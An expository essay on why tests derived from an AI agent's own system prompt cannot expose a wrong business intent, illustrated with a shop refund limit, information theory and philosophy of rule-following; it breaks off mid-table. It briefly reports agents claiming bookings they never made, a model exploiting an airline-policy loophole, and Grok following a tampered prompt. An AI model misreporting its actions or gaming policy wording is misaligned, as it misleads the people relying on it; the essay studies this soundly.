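# Deriving an AI agent's specification from its own implementation: why it is circular and where independent evidence of intent comes from

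## Agents, specifications and test oracles

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools. Businesses use agents to answer customers, change bookings, pay refunds and write code. A business usually tests an agent before letting it do such work, and a test needs some statement of what the agent should do. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that such agents often lack a standalone document of business requirements, and that their rules are scattered across the instructions and tool descriptions that the builders used to make them. Testers can collect the rules from there and check the agent against them. But if the builders made a mistake in those instructions, the rules used for testing will contain the same mistake, and an agent that follows the mistaken instructions will pass the test.

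How serious this is depends on a few distinctions that everyday talk about agents tends to blur.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. A builder turns it into an agent by adding standing instructions and a set of tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists the model, tools and instructions as an agent's three core components. Quan and colleagues write the same components as a triple, A = (M, π, T), where M is the model, π the system prompt and T the set of available tools.

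The builder uses the system prompt to give the model standing instructions on its role, its limits and often the form of its answers. As *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains, the program around the model sends this text with every request, so it applies to each step the agent takes. System prompts vary in length, and *Arbiter* (2026), which compares those of three coding agents, reports 1,490 lines for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. An agent with a short prompt may still have many rules, because builders can also put them in the tool definitions, the model's training or ordinary program code.

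A tool is conventional software that the model can call, for example to look up an order or pay out a refund. Its definition gives the tool's name, the values it needs and a description in words. In a typical exchange, the model reads a customer's message, picks a tool and fills in the values. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. An execution trace is the full record of such a run, including the state of the shop's data before and after. Testers have good reason to keep both the conversation and the data, because an agent can report an action it didn't complete. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, where success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

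An agent's implementation is everything that makes it behave as it does, including the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the code. Testing an agent means testing all of these together. Anthropic describes its own agent evaluations the same way, as evaluations of the model and the software around it together.

### Tests and their oracles

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes testing as giving a system some input and observing its response. Testing also requires something that decides whether the response was right, which software engineers call a test oracle. The oracle may be a formula, a reference program, a manual or a person who knows the business. Even a tester who only waits for a program to crash relies on an oracle, the expectation that programs should not crash.

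Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function that maps a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false, which means it may be undefined for some sequences. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle can accept an output o for an input i exactly when o = i². For an agent, the sequence is a whole trace, and there is seldom a simple equation for judging it.

They also define an ideal oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. It is a standard for judging real oracles. An oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). Real oracles are neither fully sound nor fully complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses plainer terms, calling it a "miss" when the tester passes a faulty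 program and a "false alarm" when the tester fails a correct one. If a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4, an oracle that checks only the number produces a miss.

Agents can trigger false alarms, or at least disputed ones. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in a flight-booking task from a public benchmark. The model failed the test as written, though Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. An airline might well disagree. The right verdict depends on whose wishes count, which cannot be determined from the trace.

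Anthropic's sample test for a customer-service agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns, while a second language model grades its tone. A few lines of code can check the refund against the limit, but this check assumes that 100 is the right limit. Evidence for that has to come from outside the check. The software vendor Evozon defines an oracle as a source of expected results, such as an existing system, a user manual or an individual's specialized knowledge, and adds that "it should not be the code".

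### Intent, specification, implementation and behaviour

Suppose a shop's written policy lets staff refund up to 100 euros without a manager's approval. The owner wrote the policy and stands by it. The shop then sets up an agent to deal with customers, and whoever writes the system prompt mistakenly sets the limit at 1,000 euros.

Intent, specification, implementation and behaviour are four different things. The intent is what the people entitled to decide want the agent to do and not to do, whether or not they have written it down. In the shop, that person is the owner. A specification is a statement of required, permitted and forbidden behaviour against which someone judges the agent. Quan and colleagues write such statements in a fixed form: the conditions under which a rule applies, the event that triggers it, the behaviour it requires or prohibits, and any exceptions. The implementation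 is the agent as built, including the 1,000 in its prompt. Its behaviour is what it does with actual customers.

AI safety researchers have long used a similar division. In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they put into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the three with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot moves the mug within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the robot's actual behaviour.

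None of this is unique to machine learning, as Alexander (2018) remarked in *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers soon after the terms appeared. Rudner and Toner find the same pattern in offices, where managers who want employees to understand a topic require everyone to attend annual training, and the employees sit through it but mostly ignore it.

Later papers named the gaps between the three levels of specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "misspecification" for a designer's mistake that opens a gap between the ideal and design specifications. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the three levels as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. It calls a gap between wishes and blueprint outer misalignment, and a gap between blueprint and behaviour inner misalignment.

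The fit with the four notions is close but not perfect:

| Notion | In the shop | Nearest term of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The owner wants no refund above 100 euros without approval | Ideal specification |
| Specification | The written refund policy | None of its own |
| Implementation | Model, refund tool, system prompt with the limit of 1,000 | Design specification, so far as it carries the designers' instructions |
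| Behaviour | The refunds the agent pays | Revealed specification |

The second row has a gap because DeepMind's researchers had in mind systems that learn from an objective, where the designers' formal statement of what they want also shapes the system. Kenton and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough to include the training environment and the learning algorithm. That usage works for someone building a system, but a tester also needs a word for a document like the shop's policy, which stays outside the system and is used to judge it. The policy is not the ideal specification either, because a real policy can be out of date or badly drafted, while the ideal specification is hypothetical and free of error by definition.

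### Execution faults and specification faults

An execution fault occurs when an agent does not do what its specification requires. For now, we treat the system prompt as the specification. In this example, the prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds above 1,000 euros. A customer returns a sofa and asks for 1,400 euros, and the agent commits an execution fault by paying without asking a manager.

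The next customer returns a lamp and asks for a 400 euro refund. The agent pays again, this time following its prompt exactly. The owner is still unhappy, because the policy required approval for anything over 100 euros. This is a specification fault, meaning that the specification departs from the intent. A more obedient model would not help, because it would follow the same faulty specification more reliably.

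The two faults need different repairs. The shop could try to fix the first with a better model, clearer wording or a check inside the refund tool that blocks large payments. To fix the second, somebody has to notice that a number is wrong and change it. Either fault can also hide the other. The 1,400-euro sofa refund exceeds both limits, so a tester who saw only that refund could blame the model, fix it and never learn that the prompt was also wrong.

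Engineers call the corresponding checks verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is what people want. In the traditional wording, which Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) use in *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, validation ensures "we are building the right thing" and verification that "we are building it right". The sofa refund is a matter for verification and the lamp refund for validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, follows the same order in its chapter on building trustworthy systems. Developers specify the properties they want, validate that these are desirable, design and implement the system, and verify the result. The Consensus describes validating whether a specification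 will have the desired effects on society as fundamentally challenging. Validating a refund limit is far easier, provided someone thinks to ask the owner.

Real failures are not always easy to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can carry out its task effectively and still bring about what its designers wanted to avoid. It warns against automatically blaming the objective, because investigators have to establish whether the failure came from the specification, what the system learned, its execution or some mixture of these. The paper also cautions that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, since much depends on the task and the surroundings. If the shop sold nothing for more than 80 euros, for example, the wrong limit might stay in the prompt for years without causing any harm.

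### The double role of the system prompt

So far we have treated the system prompt as the specification. That is right for one purpose, which is testing whether a language model follows instructions, as a company that makes such models would want to do. By that standard, the model passes in the lamp case.

The shop, however, wants to know whether the agent as a whole does what the owner wants. The system prompt is now one of the parts under test, like the refund tool and the code, and the 1,000 in it is a defect like a wrong constant in an ordinary program. The agent fails when judged by the written policy. Both verdicts on the lamp refund are correct because one concerns the model and the other concerns the whole agent. The fault behind the 400 euros is a specification fault when the model is tested against the prompt, but an execution fault caused by the prompt when the whole agent is tested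 against the policy. Saying that the agent met its specification therefore means little without stating what was tested and which document served as the specification.

This muddle is easier to avoid in conventional software. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024) notes that requirements there are separate from code, whereas people who program with prompts state the requirements in the prompt itself. Chakraborty and Steghöfer took 359 opening prompts that developers had written to coding assistants, had a language model sort the contents and reviewed the result by hand. Of the 290 prompts that concerned coding, 288 combined a requirement with some direction on how to meet it. These were requests for programs, not system prompts for agents, so the figure is only suggestive here, but developers probably mix the two in system prompts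 as well.

Developers also revise system prompts the way they revise code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* describes Ark, a research prototype whose system prompt has grown from 13 lines to 33. One revision requires the model to read every file before proposing changes to it. The developers added this rule to correct faulty behaviour, so it is a bug fix to the agent as well as an instruction to the model.

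Some developers try to separate the specification from the implementation. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) cites the framework DSPy, in which a programmer writes a "signature" that states what a step must do. DSPy treats the prompt's wording as a replaceable implementation detail, so developers can reword the prompt and check that the step still does its job. Stating the requirement separately helps, but it does not make the requirement correct, since a programmer who wrongly believes that the limit is 1,000 will write 1,000 in the signature.

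Most confusion about testing agents comes from switching between the two roles in the middle of an argument. The system prompt tells the model what to do, but it is also part of the thing under test, so a tester who uses it to decide what the agent ought to do is judging the whole agent by one of its own parts. This mistake is most tempting when an agent is already in use and nobody wrote down the requirements. Anthropic warns that teams who put off writing tests end up reverse-engineering their success criteria from a live system. The result is a derived specification, one that testers have extracted from the implementation they are about to test. For the shop's agent, it would contain the line "refunds up to 1,000 euros need no approval", so the lamp refund would pass.

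## Why a derived specification cannot reveal a wrong intent

The lamp refund passes because the tester's rule and the agent's instruction come from the same line of the prompt. Programmers meet the same problem in ordinary code. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, compared ways of testing applications that coding agents had written. They note that a rule which the code implements consistently but incorrectly will pass every test derived from that code. The "wrong intent" in such a case is the builders' mistaken version of what the owner wants. The argument that derived tests cannot expose it has three premises:

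1. The derived specification depends on the intent only through the implementation. Whoever extracts the rules works from the prompt, the tool definitions and the code, and has no other access to what the owner wants.
2. The extraction is faithful. The extracted rules match the ones in the implementation, including any mistakes.
3. Testers judge the agent's behaviour only against the derived specification.

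Once the implementation is known, the results of tests derived from it add no information about whether it matches the intent, because an agent that obeys its prompt passes those tests even if the prompt is wrong.

The words "given the implementation" matter because a system prompt is usually decent evidence of what its owner wants. Most builders try to build what the owner asked for, so a limit of 1,000 euros in the prompt is some reason to think the owner wanted that limit. Testing the agent against rules copied from the prompt adds nothing to that reason.

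### The argument in symbols

Let W stand for what the owner wants, A for the implementation, S for the derived specification and R for the test results. The intent shapes the implementation, which in turn shapes the derived specification:

W → A → S

Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it by conditional independence, which means that the two ends of the chain are independent of each other for anyone who knows the middle. In the shop's case:

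P(S | A, W) = P(S | A)

Somebody who has the prompt and wants to predict what the extractor will write gains nothing by phoning the owner. The prompt has 1,000 in it, so the extractor will write 1,000, whether the owner wanted 100, 500 or 1,000. The test results depend on the agent's behaviour, the derived rules and chance, none of which has any other link to the owner, so P(R | A, W) = P(R | A) as well. Tulsiani points out that a Markov chain also holds in reverse, which gives the tester's side of the matter:

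P(W | A, R) = P(W | A)

A tester who knows the implementation should therefore have the same beliefs about the owner's wishes before and after the tests.

Information theory measures this as mutual information, I(X; Y), the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains it with a game of guessing the suit of a playing card. With four equally likely suits, the uncertainty is two bits. Learning the colour reduces it to one bit, so the colour carries one bit of information about the suit, whereas the number on the card carries none.

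For the chain above, the data-processing inequality states that I(W; S) ≤ I(W; A). In words, the derived specification contains at most as much information about the owner's wishes as the implementation does. The proof is short. The information that A and S together carry about W splits up in two ways:

I(W; A, S) = I(W; A) + I(W; S | A) = I(W; S) + I(W; A | S)

Conditional independence makes I(W; S | A) zero, and I(W; A | S) cannot be negative, so I(W; A) is at least as large as I(W; S).

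At best, an extractor reaches equality. Tulsiani's example of equality is a series of coin tosses, where the number of heads contains all the information that the full series does about the coin's bias. A perfect derived specification would likewise keep all of a long system prompt's evidence about the owner's wishes in a shorter form. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* qualifies this by stating that processing loses information "in the absence of additional information sources". Most of the practical exceptions to the argument are cases where such sources exist.

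### What a pass is worth

Suppose a tester has read the shop's prompt and thinks there is a 10% chance that the refund limit is wrong. The figure is illustrative, but people often get such rules wrong. The benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in a well-known test of airline agents have known problems in the task itself or its grading.

The tester now runs the derived tests and the agent passes. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the limit is wrong:

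P(wrong | pass) = P(pass | wrong) × 0.1 / [P(pass | wrong) × 0.1 + P(pass | right) × 0.9]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner disagrees with the agent's prompt. The agent's chance of passing a test derived from that prompt, q, depends on how well it follows the prompt, and is the same whether or not the owner agrees with it. If the agent passes, the chance that the owner disagrees is 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9q), which is still 10% for any q above zero. Running more derived tests would not change this.

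Suppose that someone compares the limit with the owner's written policy, and that this check flags 80% of wrong limits and 5% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents about which the tester is equally unsure, if 95% of them pass their derived tests.

| What the tester learns | Agents with a wrong limit | Agents with a right limit | Chance that the limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
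| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The agent passes the derived tests | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| The agent fails the derived tests | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| The independent check raises no alarm | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| The independent check raises an alarm | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The tester starts with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the limit is wrong. The independent check removes 0.21 bits on average, and the derived tests remove none.

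An independent source can be much worse than this one and still help. A check that caught only 30% of wrong limits and had the same 5% false alarm rate would lower the 10% to 7.6% when it raised no alarm. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which language models wrote tests for short programs. The researchers deliberately made the task descriptions vague or incomplete, and tests written from them still found more faults than tests written with the code in view.

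The philosopher Mayo (2019) argues in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. The derived tests may severely test whether the agent follows its prompt, but they don't test whether the prompt has the right limit.

Epistemologists call the same mistake bootstrapping. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who judges how much fuel she has by a gauge she has never checked. If she also counts each reading as a success for the gauge, she will soon have a perfect record and conclude that it is reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* objects that she needs an independent check, such as a dipstick. The written refund policy provides that check for the shop.

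Failed derived tests can still give a tester who has not read the implementation some reason to distrust a limit in it. Builders who copy a limit wrongly may also be careless with the tools, so repeated failures cast some doubt on the limit too. But the tester learns only about the implementation this way, and a complete reading of it would have shown at least as much.

### Failing an agent that behaves well

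Besides failing to reveal the wrong limit, the derived tests can do harm. Say a customer asks for 900 euros back on a damaged wardrobe, and the agent declines because the sum is too large for a refund that nobody has approved. The owner would be pleased, since the sum is far above the limit in the written policy. But the request meets every condition in the prompt, so the derived test requires a payment and the agent fails. The developers will probably reword the prompt or change the model until the agent pays, which takes it further from what the owner wants.

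*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) defines a misguided test as one that passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected version. An effective test does the opposite. The wardrobe test is misguided because the agent will fail it if the shop corrects the limit to 100 euros.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide". In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. The change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A tester who extracted a specification from the prompt that day would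 have listed the political response as a requirement and failed a version of Grok that declined to give it. To see that the instruction was wrong, the tester would have needed xAI's policies or its review records.

Derived tests can reject good behaviour even when the implementation contains no mistake. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark that takes coding tasks from the history of real software projects, along with tests for each change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, partly because some tests require details of the original solution that the task description never mentions, and so reject other solutions that work. OpenAI explains that developers wrote these tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for any solution. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*,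 found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the problems it examined, although these were selected because models often failed them. The shop would have the same problem if its derived tests required the agent to look up the order before the customer's name just because the prompt mentions them in that sequence.

### Where the premises fail

The weakest premise is that the derived specification depends on the intent only through the implementation. If the extractor is a language model, it was trained on many refund policies and may identify 1,000 euros as unusually high. The premise then fails, because general knowledge of what shops want gives the specification a second link to the intent. Zhao and colleagues found this effect in code, where models' descriptions of faulty methods sometimes recover the correct behaviour.

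How much this helps depends on how often the extractor queries wrong limits compared with right ones. If it queried 20% of wrong limits and 5% of right ones, a query would raise the tester's estimate that the limit is wrong from 10% to 31%, and the absence of one would lower it to 8.6%. That is some evidence, but general knowledge covers only what shops usually want. If this owner wanted 100 euros and the prompt had 150, the extractor would have no basis for querying it.

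*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and tool definitions and checks the agent's traces against them. It instructs the extracting model to take only rules that the source states directly, not inferred or assumed ones. This restriction makes sense for testing whether an agent obeys its prompt, but it also excludes the outside knowledge that might have exposed a wrong limit. The first two premises therefore hold more or less by design for the rules AgentPex takes from the agent itself.

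Without the premise of faithful extraction, we can no longer conclude that an obedient agent always passes, but the results still carry no information about the intent. Suppose the extractor types 100 instead of 1,000 by accident. The lamp refund now fails, someone investigates, and the shop may, by luck, discover the wrong limit. But the extractor was just as likely to make that slip if the owner had wanted 1,000, so the failed test is no evidence of which limit the owner wanted.

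Faithful extraction also leaves out whatever the source leaves out. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a language model derive rules from the written request for each program. Tests based on these rules raised no false alarms, but they caught only 47% of the bugs that tests based on human-written rules caught. The missing rules included error conditions that the request never stated. Explicitly prompting the model for error and boundary conditions improved detection, but a person was still needed to get those conditions right. The model had a request from outside the program, so rules derived from an implementation could easily have larger gaps.

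Shukla and colleagues found such a gap when they tested a source-control application, similar to GitHub, whose requirements document specified that the history of changes would only grow. When two people saved changes at the same moment, the application accepted both and then lost one. Tests derived from the code checked for similar clashes elsewhere in the application but missed this one, because the faulty part of the code, unlike the parts the tests covered, contained no guarantee about simultaneous use.

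A derived specification can also omit the purpose of the rules. The airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found depended on three rules: passengers could not modify basic economy flights, they could change their cabin class, and they could modify flights in the other cabins. The model upgraded the passenger first and then changed the flight. Every step complied with the written rules and would have satisfied a specification that listed them accurately, but the benchmark's graders expected a refusal. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour stopped once the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent modification by any route.

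The premise that testers judge behaviour only against the derived specification is false whenever someone judges the results by another standard. A shop assistant who reads the lamp conversation may remember the real policy. The tester can also seek out another standard by asking the owner whether the extracted rules are right. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* points out that processing data can make calculations feasible and results easier to see, even though it creates no information. An owner who would never read a thousand lines of prompt might immediately spot "refunds up to 1,000 euros need no approval" in a list of twenty rules. Extraction makes the rule easier to check, but the evidence about the intent comes from the owner.

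A wrong limit can also come to light without outside evidence. Suppose the refund tool's description sets a limit of 100 euros and the prompt sets 1,000. The owner cannot want both, so at least one is wrong, and anyone who collects the rules will notice the conflict. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the evidence was already in the implementation and the extraction only drew attention to it. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a similar use of self-checking. Asking a crystal ball whether it is reliable is foolish, but a witness's long and detailed testimony can help us judge that witness critically.

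When two parts of a program contradict each other, the code alone does not show which part is wrong. In a chat application that Shukla and colleagues tested, one part of the code decided whether to show a button for removing another member, and another part carried out the removal. When the two members had equal rank, the first part hid the button but the second allowed the removal. Tests with and without the requirements document both found the mismatch, but only the document showed that the removal should be allowed. The method without the document proposed changing the removal code, which was already correct. If the builders had made the same mistake in both parts, there would have been no mismatch to find.

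### What derived tests still find

A specification derived from an agent's prompt is still a reasonable standard for finding execution faults, where the agent fails to do what the prompt requires. This check needs no outside statement of intent. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits a deployed agent, meant to help people reflect, against its own system prompt. The agent followed countable rules fairly well. In one study, 72% of its replies kept to the two-sentence limit, and 98% of sessions had the scripted ending. But it validated users in roughly a third of its turns, although the prompt told it not to. Only one of two prompts told it to challenge users, and that instruction made no difference.

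Tests derived from code also find faults that a requirements document would not lead anyone to look for. Shukla and colleagues tested 25 applications by checking general rules on many generated inputs. One method took its rules from the code alone, and the other started from the requirements document and read the code afterwards. Together they found 169 distinct bugs, of which 43 turned up only with the code-based method and 56 only with the other. The study used a language model to determine what counted as a bug, and people who checked 25 cases agreed with the result in all of them. About half of the 43 bugs concerned badly formed input. In one shop application, for instance, a customer who left the quantity empty got one item in the basket. In another application, the registration form checked a username as typed, but the program stored a slightly different version, and the member could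 no longer log in. No product document mentioned how the program stored names, but the fault was detectable because two parts of the code were inconsistent with each other.

Derived tests are also useful as regression tests, which take present behaviour as correct and report later changes. If a new version of the model starts refusing refunds of 50 euros, the shop will want to know, and a test based on last month's behaviour will report it. But such tests will also report any change to the 1,000-euro limit as a regression, even if that limit was a mistake.

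### The objection that the specification is whatever the builders built

Someone might object that this argument assumes a standard that doesn't exist. Many shops have no written refund policy, and the prompt is the only precise statement of their rules. It is in daily use, and nobody has complained. On this view, the system's specification is what the builders built, and there is no separate intent for a derived specification to miss.

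If this is taken as a definition, specification faults are impossible. The owner who objects to the lamp refund would be confused about what the word "specification" means, and xAI would have had no reason to reverse the change to Grok's prompt. People who run systems do not talk or act this way. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes an alarm at the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, on October 5, 1960. The system indicated a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The designers had not thought of the moon, so in a sense the system did what they had built it to do, but nobody concluded that it was meant to report the moon. The officials who assessed the threat doubted the alarm because of evidence from outside the system: international tensions were fairly low, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New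 York.

Smith also gives the objector some support, because a separately written specification can miss the intent too. A proof that a program is correct shows only that the program and the specification are compatible, and the specification is as likely to contain errors as the program. In Smith's example, a program must find two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but the person who wrote the specification wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to rule out the trivial answer. If that person then rules out the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Grading standards for agents have this problem too. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the airline benchmark's answer keys required agents to cancel flights that the policy forbade them to cancel.

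This is a good reason not to trust an outside specification blindly, and it is why the independent check in the refund example had a 5% false alarm rate. An outside specification still has an advantage over a derived one, because when a separately written policy disagrees with the prompt, the shop learns that one of them is wrong and can ask the owner which. A faithful copy of the prompt can never disagree with it, so it gives the shop no such warning. Smith warns that designers who specify a system purely by its internal actions can prove only that it does whatever it does, not that it does what they want.

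The objection is stronger when the people entitled to decide have looked at what the builders built and accepted it. If the owner reads the prompt, considers the 1,000-euro limit and decides to keep it, that limit is the intent from then on. The owner's decision makes it the intent, and a tester cannot find that decision in the prompt. Smith asks whose intent matters when an order passes from a president through a defence department and several contractors to a technician who writes a program about voltages. The shop has a shorter chain, from the owner to whoever wrote the prompt. That writer may have fully intended to write 1,000, perhaps after mishearing the owner, and by the writer's intent the agent has no fault.

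## What an implementation can show about what was intended

Tests derived from the shop's prompt add nothing to what the prompt already shows about the owner's wishes. But the prompt is some evidence of those wishes, and a tester with no written policy and no way to reach the owner may have little else to go on. Philosophers have long asked how much of a maker's purpose can be read off the finished object, and researchers working on robots that learn what people want have taken up the question more recently. The most sceptical answer is that the object alone settles nothing. Others take the more useful approach of treating the object as evidence and working out which questions it can settle.

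### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a sceptical argument based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates it with someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, "quus", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the person should answer 5 to keep using the word as before.

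Kripke calls the suggestion wild, but it is hard to name the fact that rules it out. All the past sums fit both functions. The person may remember learning a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can give the words of that rule a deviant reading too. More records would not help, since the sceptic grants perfect memory and full access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour.

One reply to the sceptic, that people mean addition if they are disposed to give the sum, faces three objections. Some numbers are too large for any brain to handle, and the sceptic can define quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, a person regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake.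 Kripke adds that meaning concerns what she should answer, and a disposition only describes what she will answer.

For testing, the example of forgetting to carry when adding matters more than the example of enormous numbers. A thousand records of the shop's agent paying 400-euro refunds establish what it does, but they are consistent both with the owner wanting it to pay such sums and with the agent making the same mistake every time.

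Philosophers have tried to repair the appeal to dispositions. Jared Warren counts only the answers people give when they are clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted. The encyclopedia objects that a clear-headed person could still mean some other function and consistently get it wrong, unless "normal" conditions already include meaning addition. The same objection applies to the shop's agent, which pays the 400 euros when every part of it is working normally. David Lewis argued that addition is the more eligible meaning because adding is a way of going on as before when the numbers get big, and quadding is not. His argument is a good reason to dismiss a refund limit that changes on some arbitrary future date, but it gives no reason to prefer a limit of 100 euros to one of 1,000, since both are ordinary.

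Other replies do not appeal to behaviour. John McDowell rejects the assumption that whatever is in someone's mind needs interpreting before anything can accord with it. On Crispin Wright's account, a person's best judgement about what they intend determines what they intend. If either is right, the shop owner may have a definite intention, but a tester will not find it by watching the agent.

### When a machine malfunctions

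Kripke applied the argument to machines in his 1982 book and elaborated on it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains it with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous N, and zero otherwise. A calculator will wear out long before anyone enters numbers of that size, so its outputs can't show whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. Saying that it would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned doesn't settle the question. Malfunctioning means failing to do what it is supposed to do, so that answer already assumes the calculator is for multiplying.

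Kripke concludes that a machine x malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of some program y, so "x is malfunctioning" does not describe a physical property of x. An engineer could examine the machine and perhaps establish whether it is malfunctioning for any given y, but the examination would not show which y to use. We seldom notice this problem with ordinary machines because people designed them with definite intentions, but it would be obvious with a machine that had fallen from the sky.

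*Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual definition of computation lets us say which function a machine computes without arguing in a circle. If that is right, the shop could say with confidence which function its refund tool computes. But that function would include the mistaken limit of 1,000, and the shop would still need to know whether the owner wanted that limit.

*Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) explains that a description becomes a standard of correctness when someone gives it authority over a program, so that they change the program whenever the two disagree. Turner's example is the definition of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. By itself the definition is mathematics and refers to no program, but giving it this authority makes it a specification.

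Suppose that someone finds the same program on a scrap of paper, in a programming language they do not know. They run it on various inputs and guess that it computes the greatest common divisor. Here the definition serves as a theory of the program, so if an output disagrees with it, they will keep the program and revise the theory. Both cases use the same definition and the same test for agreement, and differ only in whether a disagreement leads someone to revise the program or the definition.

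Rules that a tester extracts from an agent start out as a theory in this sense. When the agent breaks one, either the agent is faulty or the extractor misread the prompt, and the rule has authority over the agent only if someone has given it that authority. Turner allows a theory to become a specification, as when analysts build a theory of what a client wants, revise it until it is stable, and then adopt it. He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase and says that the proposition has "hardened into a rule". But the analysts' theory was about the client, whereas a shop that adopts extracted rules in the same way turns a theory about its agent, including the 1,000 euros, into its specification.

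Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, denies that programs need purposes. That seems right for a program that someone writes idly or finds on a scrap of paper. But to mark such a program as failing, a tester still has to bring in a purpose from outside it.

### Planners and rewards

A mathematical version of the problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what can be inferred without this kind of assumption.

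In this model, three objects describe a person. A policy π gives the action the person takes in each situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. The model assumes the observer knows π perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing.

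Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever an assistant does on this evidence, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

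The division also applies to the shop if we treat the owner's wishes as the reward, the builder as the planner and the agent's behaviour as the policy. We would see a limit of 1,000 euros if the owner wanted 1,000 and the builder was careful, but also if the owner wanted 100 and the builder added a zero.

Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three very simple pairs that are compatible with any behaviour but absurd as accounts of a person. The last column of the table gives their equivalents in the shop.

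| Pair | Planner | Reward | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The owner has no wishes about refunds, and the builder would have built this agent anyway |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The owner wants exactly what the agent does |
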